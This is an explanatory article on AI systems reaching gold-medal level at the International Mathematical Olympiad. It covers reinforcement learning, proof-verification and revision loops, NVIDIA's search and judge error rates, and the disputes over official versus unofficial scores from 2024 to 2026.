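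The announcement leaves out most of what anyone would need to repeat the work. Luong and Lockhart do not explain what judged the proofs during training, or how much data and computing power the system used. They write that Gemini had "access to" the collection of solutions, which could mean that it trained on them or that it could consult them during the contest. They also thank about 50 experts for data and evaluations, so people may have marked many of the training proofs, as they did in the early rounds at DeepSeek.

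OpenAI's account comes mainly from an interview with Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, published as Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The three were the core team, and their final push lasted about two months. Wei had been developing a technique for reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Some colleagues doubted it would work, but early progress on such tasks convinced more of them.

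The model also used several agents working in parallel. Brown said the team probably could not describe the exact techniques in much detail. The interview does not explain what produced the reward when no program could check the result, a problem DeepSeek built its verifier to solve.

After a large amount of computation on P6, OpenAI's model output a statement that it had no answer. DeepSeek's reward encourages this kind of output, so OpenAI may have used something similar, though other training methods could have the same effect.

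Brown and Wei said they avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. The olympiad result is only limited evidence that their methods will, because many tasks outside mathematics have no standard of correctness like the one for proofs. A proof is harder to check than a numerical answer, but experts nearly always agree in the end on whether it is correct, and in principle someone could translate it into Lean.

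### New ability or better reliability?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have made its large gain on the AIME by learning to solve new problems, or by becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate how reliably models solve problems from which problems they can solve at all. They gave models many attempts and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt mostly measures reliability, while hundreds give a better idea of which problems the model can solve.

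Training can raise a model's average score on single attempts while making it less likely to solve some problems when it has many attempts. In an invented example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 2 per cent to zero. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model has about a 92 per cent chance of solving the second problem at least once, and the trained model has no chance.

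In mathematical tests, Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on school and contest problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of undergraduate problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the set within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

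A model with enough attempts will guess some answers correctly. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses have a 12 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 questions from a grade-school test and for five of six from the AIME. These samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

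They also found that the original models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained versions wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made existing ability easier to use but didn't add to it, and reduced the range of problems a model could solve. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new methods. Huang and Yang's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five IMO problems with better prompting and checking also suggests that models can have abilities that rarely show in a single attempt.

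This conclusion may not hold for the systems that won gold, because the models tested were small, the training problems were fairly easy, and the rewards depended on final answers. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that larger-scale training and better exploration might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing for reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems.

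NVIDIA's experiments provide a test much closer to the olympiad. The reinforcement learning specialist made 128 attempts at each of 30 hard problems and produced an accepted proof for 13. Adding 128 attempts per problem from the general model it was trained from did not raise that total. If training had narrowed the range of solvable problems, the general model should have solved some that the specialist no longer could.

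However, the specialist itself decided which proofs to accept, and it was built from a finished general-purpose release rather than a model trained only to predict text. The experiment is decent evidence against a large loss of range, but weaker evidence on whether training added anything new.

The supervised specialist's attempts raised the total from 13 problems to 18. When NVIDIA instead doubled the number of attempts by the reinforcement learning specialist, that specialist solved only one of the five additional problems. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model is able to do.

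SU-01 gives some support to the other side. Without search, it scored 57.6 per cent on IMO-ProofBench, slightly more than the 56.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model whose solutions it had imitated. It scored far lower after imitation alone, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. But nobody tested whether SU-01's starting model could solve the same problems given thousands of attempts, so reinforcement learning may only have made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

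The distinction is hard to maintain for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 80 per cent, the model will complete the proof about once in 800 attempts. At 95 per cent, it will succeed more than one time in five. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now prove something it could not have proved before in any realistic number of attempts.

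This weakens the last step of the sceptics' argument. Even if reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does sometimes, as Yue and colleagues found, it may still bring a gold medal within reach, because a model can sometimes produce the pieces of a hard proof even when it never produces the whole proof. But a correct proof among 128 attempts earns points in a contest only if the system can identify it.

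## Experiments on test-time compute: generating, checking and revising proofs

Since voting doesn't work for proofs, a system needs a judge to pick one, usually a language model that looks for mistakes. The system can also return a faulty proof to the proof-writing model with the judge's list of faults and ask for a better version. DeepSeekMath-V2, SU-01 and NVIDIA's 2026 entry all reached gold level with a loop in which models write proofs, judge them and revise the promising ones until a proof passes.

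*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares the loop with simpler ways of using more computation, with five trials on each of the six 2025 problems. A single response was right in 8 of the 30 trials. Asking the model to reflect on its response and try again raised this to 16, and combining several attempts with repeated revision raised it to 18. When a person judged instead of a model, the total was 21.

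Voting among 15 attempts used as many tokens as the combined method. On the five problems with an answer to vote on, voting was right in 12 of 25 trials and the combined method in 16. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement over a single response. None of the methods solved P6, with or without a human judge.

### Huang and Yang's pipeline

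In July 2025, Huang and Yang built their loop around Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer, and tell it to present a partial result rather than guess.
2. The model reviews its solution and improves it.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with different instructions, checks the solution line by line and writes a bug report.
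4. The model reviews the bug report to weed out mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the solution, which goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and rejects one in which serious faults keep turning up.

The second step is there because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens to think about a response. Proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand, and on olympiad problems the model nearly always reached the limit before it had finished. The second step gives it another 32,768 tokens, so part of the loop's benefit comes from letting the model think for longer.

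The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. Inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D is a critical error, because it fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, where 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. The verifier ignores everything that depends on the false step but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and continues, so one report can cover all the gaps in a proof.

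Huang and Yang's impression from using the verifier was that it seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind, though they did not measure this. If the model rejects a criticism, it can rewrite the passage to make it clearer.

Huang and Yang later ran the loop with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which solved the same five problems as Gemini. For comparison, they cite results from the testing project behind *MathArena* (2025), which had each model make 32 attempts and selected the best. Gemini got 31.6 per cent of the marks (about 13 points out of 42), Grok 4 got 21.4 per cent (about 9) and GPT-5 got 38.1 per cent (about 16), all below the bronze line of 19.

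P2 and P3 show what the loop adds. On P2, Gemini's first attempt was almost right, and the verifier caught its calculation slips. On P3, Huang and Yang generated 20 first attempts. None had to be a finished proof, because the later steps could try to repair an attempt that overlapped substantially with a correct argument.

All three models failed on P6. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and column is left uncovered. Gemini tried to prove that the minimum was the obvious figure of 4,048, but its argument wrongly assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that covers several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's.

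The best evidence for the pipeline comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The same testing project ran Huang and Yang's public code on the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 per cent with the pipeline and 57.7 per cent without it, which would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human participants. Huang and Yang did not run the test themselves, and they could not have adjusted the code to suit the problems because they released it before the contest took place.

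### The dispute over hints

The first version of Huang and Yang's experiment included hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. Critics objected that a person who had seen the problems had chosen these methods.

Huang and Yang replied that both methods are standard, and that a larger system would have one agent try induction and another try coordinates. On this view, the hint saves computation but doesn't supply an idea. If there were ten standard methods, knowing the right one would cut the work to a tenth.

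They later removed the two hints, changed nothing else, and obtained correct solutions to both problems using more computation. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved all five problems without hints. These results largely answer the objection as it applies to the models' ability, but less so as it applies to the comparison with contestants, who get nine hours and cannot retry a problem after their first result is criticized.

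NVIDIA's system gets the benefit of such hints fairly. It begins with eight sets of instructions, which tell the model, for instance, to prove small lemmas first, compare several routes, or search for counterexamples. Every problem gets all eight, so nobody has to choose which ones suit a particular problem.

### Small models in the same loop

SU-01, the 30-billion-parameter model from Shanghai, uses a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* gives its marks with and without the loop, on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad:

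| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, single attempt | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| IMO 2025, with the loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| USA 2026, single attempt | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| USA 2026, with the loop | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

On the IMO problems, the loop raises the model's score from bronze level to exactly the gold threshold. On the American problems, its 35 points equal the best score among 340 human competitors. An automatic grader marked the single attempts and human experts marked the proofs from the loop, so the comparison is imperfect. But a change of grader can hardly explain a rise from 0 or 1 to 7 on five problems, so the loop evidently does more than tidy up proofs that were nearly right.

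Six problems are a small sample, however. The gain was smaller on IMO-ProofBench, where the loop raised SU-01's score from 57.6 to 70.2 per cent, with similar gains on the basic and advanced halves.

Checking and revising a proof also used about as many tokens as starting again. On the American problems, a typical first attempt took 106,000 tokens, while a revision took 83,000 and a check nearly 29,000, or 112,000 together. The loop therefore makes sense only if a revised proof is more likely to be right than a fresh one.

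NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes another model of the same size that solved the first five problems of 2025 with a similar loop. A human expert who reviewed the proofs found some of them too long, with needless steps and leftover traces of the model's working.

### NVIDIA's search at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 contest used the same idea on a much larger scale. Moshkov and colleagues combined three checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model: the general release, the supervised specialist and the reinforcement learning specialist. In the first round, each checkpoint attempted 16 proofs with each of the eight sets of instructions, for a total of 384 per problem.

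Each of the two specialists then graded every proof eight times, using the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as DeepSeek's verifier. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were 1.

If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs and attached up to eight criticisms to each. Every checkpoint then wrote four revisions of each proof, or up to 192 new proofs per round. These joined the earlier ones in a common pool, so a good first-round proof could still be revised in the eighth and last round.

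A checkpoint stopped writing once it had produced an accepted proof, while the others finished the round, so a problem could end with three finalists. Each of the three checkpoints then marked every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. The system submitted the proof with the highest average over its 48 marks, or the shorter proof in a tie. If no proof had been accepted, it submitted the highest-ranked one in the pool.

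The table shows when the system found each proof it submitted, and at what cost.

| Problem | Round | Tokens up to that proof | GPU-hours up to that proof | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 5.6 million | 12 | 459 |
| P2 | 2 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
| P3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| P4 | 1 | 20 million | 43 | 487 |
| P5 | 1 | 36 million | 77 | 534 |
| P6 | 2 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |
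| Total | | 707 million | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The full run generated 2.31 billion tokens, so the system had everything it would submit before it had done a third of the work. On the four problems it solved, the extra computation went into finishing the round. On P3 and P6, which earned one point each, the search continued until the deadline and used more than half of the GPU-hours.

The contest limit of four and a half hours did not affect the medal, because the system had finalised all six submissions within 100 minutes. The system found a better proof of P6 after the deadline, using another 890 GPU-hours, but its own judges did not accept that proof either.

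Of the four solved problems, only P2 needed a revision. NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, so without that revision it would have missed gold if its best first-round proof of P2 had lost two or more points.

### What revision and variety add

Moshkov and colleagues used 30 development problems, worth 210 points in total, to find out which parts of the design mattered. Twenty were new, written with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent contests. Three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, marked each proof, and the lowest mark counted.

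The first two columns below count a problem only if the system has accepted a proof of it. The last column also counts the best available proof for each problem without an accepted one.

| Who writes and judges the proofs | After round 1 | After round 8 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Supervised specialist | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning specialist | 47 | 152 | 180 |
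| All three combined | 91 | 167 | 188 |

The general release had accepted proofs for five problems after the first round and for 23 after the eighth. These figures exaggerate the effect of revision, because some first-round proofs that the judges had not accepted were already worth points. A fairer estimate uses the reinforcement learning specialist's top-ranked first-round proof of every problem, accepted or not. Those proofs scored 135 out of 210 in a separate test with slightly different settings, compared with 180 after the full search, so revision seems to add roughly 45 points.

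Doubling the specialist's first attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the total only from 135 points to 139. Spending the same number of tokens instead on 64 attempts by the supervised specialist raised it to 159.

Arithmetic partly explains the difference. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts on average, it will almost certainly succeed within 128 attempts, and doubling that number adds almost nothing. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, going from 128 to 256 attempts raises its chance from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent. Extra attempts make a large difference only for problems in a fairly narrow range between these two cases. A model trained differently may quite often solve a problem that the first model rarely solves.

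The final scores are weaker evidence that variety helps, because the combined system made three times as many first attempts as any checkpoint on its own. Its eight-point lead over the best single checkpoint may be partly due to the extra computation.

Some plausible refinements didn't help. When Moshkov and colleagues gave the model lessons drawn from all earlier attempts at a problem, it produced accepted proofs for 42 of 51 difficult problems, compared with 44 for the ordinary loop. When asked to combine the best parts of four proofs, the model solved 22 of 47 problems in one round, the same number as when it revised one proof at a time.

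They also tried to reduce the amount of judging by giving each first attempt three quick verdicts instead of up to 64 and keeping only the best 32 attempts. To test this, they took problems that the ordinary loop had solved after the first round and traced each accepted proof back to the first attempt it grew from. The quick check would have discarded that attempt in 44 per cent of cases. Human experts read 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The other concerned a problem whose statement lacked some necessary assumptions. Correct proofs often grow out of attempts that look unpromising at first, so discarding attempts early can prevent those proofs from being found.

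### The judges' two kinds of mistake

A judge can accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Moshkov and colleagues measured both mistakes on 300 proofs from the development problems, including all 25 that the combined system had accepted. They counted a proof as correct if the outside panel gave it 7 points.

| Judges | Full scores required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
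| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Supervised specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists (contest rule) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The percentages imply that 123 of the proofs were correct and 177 were wrong. The contest rule accepted 23 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. If it had allowed two dissenting verdicts, it would have accepted 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones.

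Rejecting four out of five correct proofs does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong proof can end the search while the problem is still unsolved. A correct proof that the judges reject stays in the pool, usually with a high average score, and the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better. On the development problems, such fallback submissions raised the combined system's score from 167 to 188.

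### Verdicts that go wrong together

If each verdict on a wrong proof had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing the error, all 16 verdicts would miss it once in 65,536 cases. In the test, the contest rule let through 2 of 177 wrong proofs, or 1.1 per cent, more than 700 times that rate. The obvious explanation is that the judges tend to miss the same errors.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because the 300 proofs included every accepted proof but only a sample of the rest. Based on how many problems remained unsolved after each round, the whole run could have produced about 21,500 proofs, which would make the rate of false acceptances closer to one in 10,000. Independent verdicts that were wrong half the time would produce about one false acceptance in every three runs of that size, so two in one run would be unlikely but not astonishing.

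The general release provides better evidence of shared blind spots, because it was not used to decide which proofs the system accepted. It gave eight full scores to 56 of the 177 wrong proofs. If its verdicts had been independent and wrong half the time, fewer than one wrong proof would have received eight full scores on average. It also gave eight full scores to both of the wrong proofs that the specialists had accepted.

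The outside panel deducted one point from one of those two proofs for a formality. The other proof relied on swapping columns. SU-01 tried the same step on P6 of 2025, where the problem is easy to see because moving a column can split a rectangular tile in two.

Using a different model as the judge helped more than asking the same one again. The supervised specialist alone accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement learning specialist caught six of them, and the general release caught two. Variety also helped in writing proofs, for much the same reason.

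NVIDIA's judges and the outside panel shared another weakness, which was that they gave too much partial credit. They estimated 32 points for a submission that officially earned 30. Full marks on four problems account for 28, so they gave P3 and P6 about four points between them instead of two. The judges had not mistaken these proofs for complete solutions, since the search on both problems continued until the deadline.

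Moshkov and colleagues attribute the gap to a blind spot that different models share. The lack of official marking schemes, which set the credit for partial progress, may also have contributed, since neither group of models had them. The error was twice the margin by which the system won gold.

### What counts as a current model?

In July 2025, the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro was below bronze level at the olympiad when it chose the best of its own attempts, but it could reach gold in Huang and Yang's loop. Forecasters who looked only at how models performed in a single response underestimated what the models could already do. Epoch AI reached a similar view from different evidence, noting that Google's Deep Think version of Gemini had solved a medium-hard problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad two months before the IMO.

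SU-01 scored 21 points without the search and 35 with it, but the extra 14 points can't be credited to the search alone, because it works only if the model can write useful pieces of a proof and recognise at least some of its mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 differ greatly in size and training, yet all five solved P1 to P5 of 2025 when run with a search of this kind. The search greatly improved their results, but none of them solved P6, the hardest problem.

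Training also helped. On NVIDIA's development problems, reinforcement learning added 18 points to the general release's score with the same loop. Revision added more, about 45 points for the trained model, but the general release had already been trained heavily in mathematics.

By 2026 a separate loop may no longer have been necessary. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that July, scored 42 on the 2026 problems without tools or any outside program to manage repeated attempts. The model could use up to 256,000 tokens per problem, or at most about 1.5 million for all six problems, whereas NVIDIA's system used 707 million to reach its submitted proofs.

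If that account is right, a single response from a current model could do better than a large search with a different model in the same month. But the response may itself include some searching. An allowance of 256,000 tokens, nearly eight times what Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025, leaves plenty of room to draft a proof, find a mistake and start again before answering.

The price of a gold-level score also appears to have fallen sharply. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from Cline, which makes a programming agent, reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 problems for about 12 cents. The result comes from one run in Cline's own test, with unofficial grading. If that grading was two points too high, as NVIDIA's internal marking was, the true score would be just below gold.

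## Results at the olympiad, 2024 to 2026

IMO graders have marked some AI systems' solutions, and experts chosen by the developers have marked others. By 2026, language models were marking many more. The same score can be more or less trustworthy depending on who awarded it.

| Year | System | Solved in full | Points | Gold line | Time | Language | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | P1, P2, P4, P6 | 28 | 29 | Minutes to three days per problem | Formal | Mathematicians working with Google DeepMind |
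| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | P1 to P5 | 35 | 35 | Contest limit | Natural | IMO |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | P1 to P5 | 35 | 35 | Contest limit | Natural | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | P1 to P6 | 42 | 29 | Organisers' limit | Unclear | IMO, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | P1 to P6 | 42 | 29 | Organisers' limit | Unclear | IMO, according to Xiaohongshu |
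| 2026 | NVIDIA's open system | P1, P2, P4, P5 | 30 | 29 | Under 100 minutes per session | Natural | IMO |
| 2026 | Four systems in Deedy Das's test | P1 to P6 | 42 each | 29 | Unclear | Unclear | Agents built on Claude |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Cline's test | P1 to P6 | 42 | 29 | Unclear | Natural | Language models |

The best official score was 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. In 2024 there was no official AI score at all.

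### 2024: one point short of gold

Google DeepMind's two systems earned full marks on four problems and no points on P3 and P5. One more point would have brought them to the gold-medal threshold. A contestant who is stuck may still earn a point for a useful observation, but a program that searches for a complete formal proof usually has nothing to submit when the search fails.

The mathematicians who marked the solutions, including Timothy Gowers, worked with the company and were not part of the contest's own marking. According to The Express Tribune, the IMO first officially coordinated with AI developers in 2025. The lack of official marking matters little for these solutions, because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs and the graders mainly had to confirm that each one proved what the problem asked.

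The time the systems took is a bigger qualification. In a passage Willison quotes, Google said that its systems solved one problem within minutes and spent up to three days on the others. If even one of the four solutions took that long, the systems would have scored at most 21 points under the contestants' time limit, and perhaps as few as 7.

Besides translating the problems into formal languages, experts had to put the finished proofs back into ordinary mathematics, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains.

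### 2025: two scores of 35

In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model each solved P1 to P5 in ordinary prose, within the contest's time limit. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. Epoch AI considered the five solved problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Neither model solved P6, which, according to Willison, only six of the 630 human contestants solved. Among the contestants, 46 also scored 35 and 26 scored higher, including five with perfect scores, so either model would have tied for 27th place.

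Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google officially entered. Entering meant working with the organisers and having them certify the result, but AI systems could not officially compete, according to Scientific American. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

OpenAI tested its model on the 2025 problems without entering the contest. Axios reports that the company decided to do so after seeing how the model performed on related tasks. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on its score. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the IMO had approached the company about taking part in a version of the contest that did not use natural language.

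Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's graders had not used the official marking guidelines, so nobody could verify its claim to gold. The score supports his objection, because OpenAI's model had exactly the minimum for gold and would have dropped to silver if an official grader had deducted a single point. Google's model also scored exactly the minimum, but official graders had read its five proofs and deducted nothing.

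Graders find it easiest to agree on complete solutions. A commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explained that a clean proof along the expected lines is quick to mark, while a messy or unfinished one requires a common rule for how many points to deduct for each gap. OpenAI claimed to have five complete proofs and no answer to P6, so its total included no partial credit.

OpenAI and Google both published their solutions, so others could check them for gaps. One commenter read both companies' answers to P1, P4 and P5 and thought they would all most likely get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to P4 repeated itself at length. Another found OpenAI's prose weird but considered the proofs they had read complete. These were informal readings of only some of the proofs, but they agree with the three medallists' verdict. OpenAI's score of 35 was unofficial but probably correct.

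The proofs alone could not show whether the models had received help. At the time of that discussion, neither company appeared to have published its prompts. The commenter who explained the grading said that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for P4 would basically have been cheating. Even a single number may reveal the structure of the answer.

Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the validity of the steps did not depend on the choice of graders.

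### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

Alexander Wei posted OpenAI's score on 19 July 2025, and Google announced its own on 21 July. According to The Express Tribune, the IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to publish them on 28 July.

Google had permission to announce its results early. Demis Hassabis wrote that the company had at first held back out of respect for the IMO Board's request that all AI laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Willison preserved this statement and a reply from Brown, who said that OpenAI had spoken with a member of the IMO's board before sharing its results.

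The disagreement is partly about whom the request covered. Hassabis said it applied to all AI laboratories. The Express Tribune describes a request to the companies cooperating with the IMO, and OpenAI was not one of them. If the Express Tribune is right, OpenAI broke no agreement, although it could still have given the students more time. According to second-hand accounts online, IMO coordinators called the announcement rude. Some critics said OpenAI had not even waited for the closing ceremony, but other accounts put the announcement just after it.

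The complaints went beyond OpenAI. That month the IOI, the school programming olympiad, was discussing whether to have AI companies compete on site, an idea that came from talks with sponsors. In the minutes (IOI, 2025), one committee member cited the IMO's experience as a warning, describing an "immense backlash" over the companies' participation, with a lack of transparency among the main concerns.

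As an example of transparency, the coordinator who criticised the marking at the IMO's closing party noted that a contestant's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. No similar rule bound the companies. A developer whose model did badly could say nothing, so the known AI scores are a selection of the better ones.

### 2026: the official scores

Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score in July 2026. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Jurnalul reports that Huawei's entry also went through the official process.

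These scores have less outside confirmation than Google's 2025 score, which the IMO's president gave in a statement. The Straits Times quotes only the two companies on their results. The closing notice that the IMO (2026) published on 20 July does not mention AI, and none of the six news items the IMO lists from 16 May to 24 July reports an AI score.

This silence is only weak evidence against the claims. Huawei did not announce its result until 22 July, and the organisers may have left announcements to the companies. The IMO could also easily deny a false claim of official marking. Moshkov and colleagues separately report that IMO graders marked NVIDIA's submission, so official grading of AI systems did take place that year. Both perfect scores are probably genuine, but there is less public evidence for them than for Google's 35.

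Xiaohongshu earned its 42 points with a branch of the model dots3-note Preview running inside an internal harness, a program that organises the model's work (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). By the account of dots studio, the company's AI laboratory, this system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Some coverage instead credited the score to dots3-note Preview itself, which the laboratory released on 14 August. Anyone can download the released model, but that does not make it possible to rerun the contest entry.

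Less is known about Celia, Huawei's assistant, which is called Xiaoyi in Chinese. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, an anonymous 0dev post, attributes the result to an agent system built on Huawei's open model openPangu 2.0 Pro and praises the system's "tool collaboration". These claims have little support elsewhere, so they are weak evidence that an openly available model earned a perfect official score.

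NVIDIA's score of 30 is lower but much better documented. The company published its submitted proofs, the marks for each problem and the computation it used. Each of the four proofs that earned full marks passed the system's final internal check within 76 minutes of the start of the relevant session. After the deadline, the system found a better proof of P6, which would have raised the total to 33 if the official graders had agreed with the mathematicians who marked it unofficially.

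NVIDIA's system had no external tools, while Xiaohongshu's used tools to check and improve its proofs, so the 12-point difference between NVIDIA's entry and the perfect ones does not reflect only the quality of the underlying models. If those tools could run calculations or search for counterexamples, they may have helped most on hard problems such as P3 and P6, where NVIDIA's system lost all 12 points.

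Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have announced an official score in 2026, though either may have entered, because developers can keep their scores private. OpenAI was a sponsor of the IMO's governing association. According to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026), the company offered the gold medallists a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro.

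### Deedy Das's test

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four AI systems: a model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, a system from Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Straits Times, he reported that each scored 42 points and wrote on LinkedIn that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math".

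The marks were not official, despite that wording. Jurnalul reports that agents built on Claude graded the solutions, and criticizes much of the international press for treating all six perfect scores as equivalent. Its claim about the graders calls for some caution, because it gives no source for it and dates the 2024 silver to the wrong year. It also omits NVIDIA from its discussion of which of the year's results were official.

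If Jurnalul is right, agents built on another version of Claude, or perhaps the same one, gave Anthropic's model its perfect score. These agents could have missed errors that the model tends to make. NVIDIA's search had this problem in its development tests, where all three versions of its model gave full marks to an invalid proof.

Axiom Math's score should depend least on the graders if its system, AxiomProver, worked as usual. AxiomProver writes its solutions in Lean, so a grader would only have to compare the formal statements with the original problems.

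### Cline's test of eight models

Cline ran eight models on the same problems and published each model's marks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded every proof blind to which model had written it. When their marks differed, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided. The graders had a marking rubric and reference solutions, including some in Lean.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
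| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

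The models had no browsing tool, only one for submitting a solution, and Cline checked the records of their work for signs of internet use. The problems were too new for the models to have trained on them. The test is more informative than Das's because other people can inspect the solutions.

However, Cline gave each model several attempts and kept its best score on each problem. A model with an independent one-in-two chance of solving each of the six problems would average 21 points in a single attempt. With three attempts and only the best mark on each problem counted, its average would rise to about 37, well above the 2026 gold line. Huang and Yang's pipeline also uses repeated attempts, but it has to select which proof to submit before grading, whereas Cline selected the best attempts after they were graded.

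Another weakness of the three scores of 30 is that they rely on partial credit. Each consists of 21 points for complete solutions to P1, P4 and P5 and 9 points for partial work on the other three problems. NVIDIA's submission reached the same total with four complete solutions and only 2 points of partial credit. Its internal judges had given that unfinished work about 4 points, twice the official figure. If Cline's graders were equally generous, official grading would have given the three models about 25 or 26 points, clearly below gold. Cline's graders may have been more accurate, since they had a rubric and reference solutions that NVIDIA's judges lacked.

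Kimi K3's gold-level score is safer. Its four complete solutions are worth 28 points, so it needs only one more for gold, and Cline's graders gave it 7 on P2 and P6 combined.

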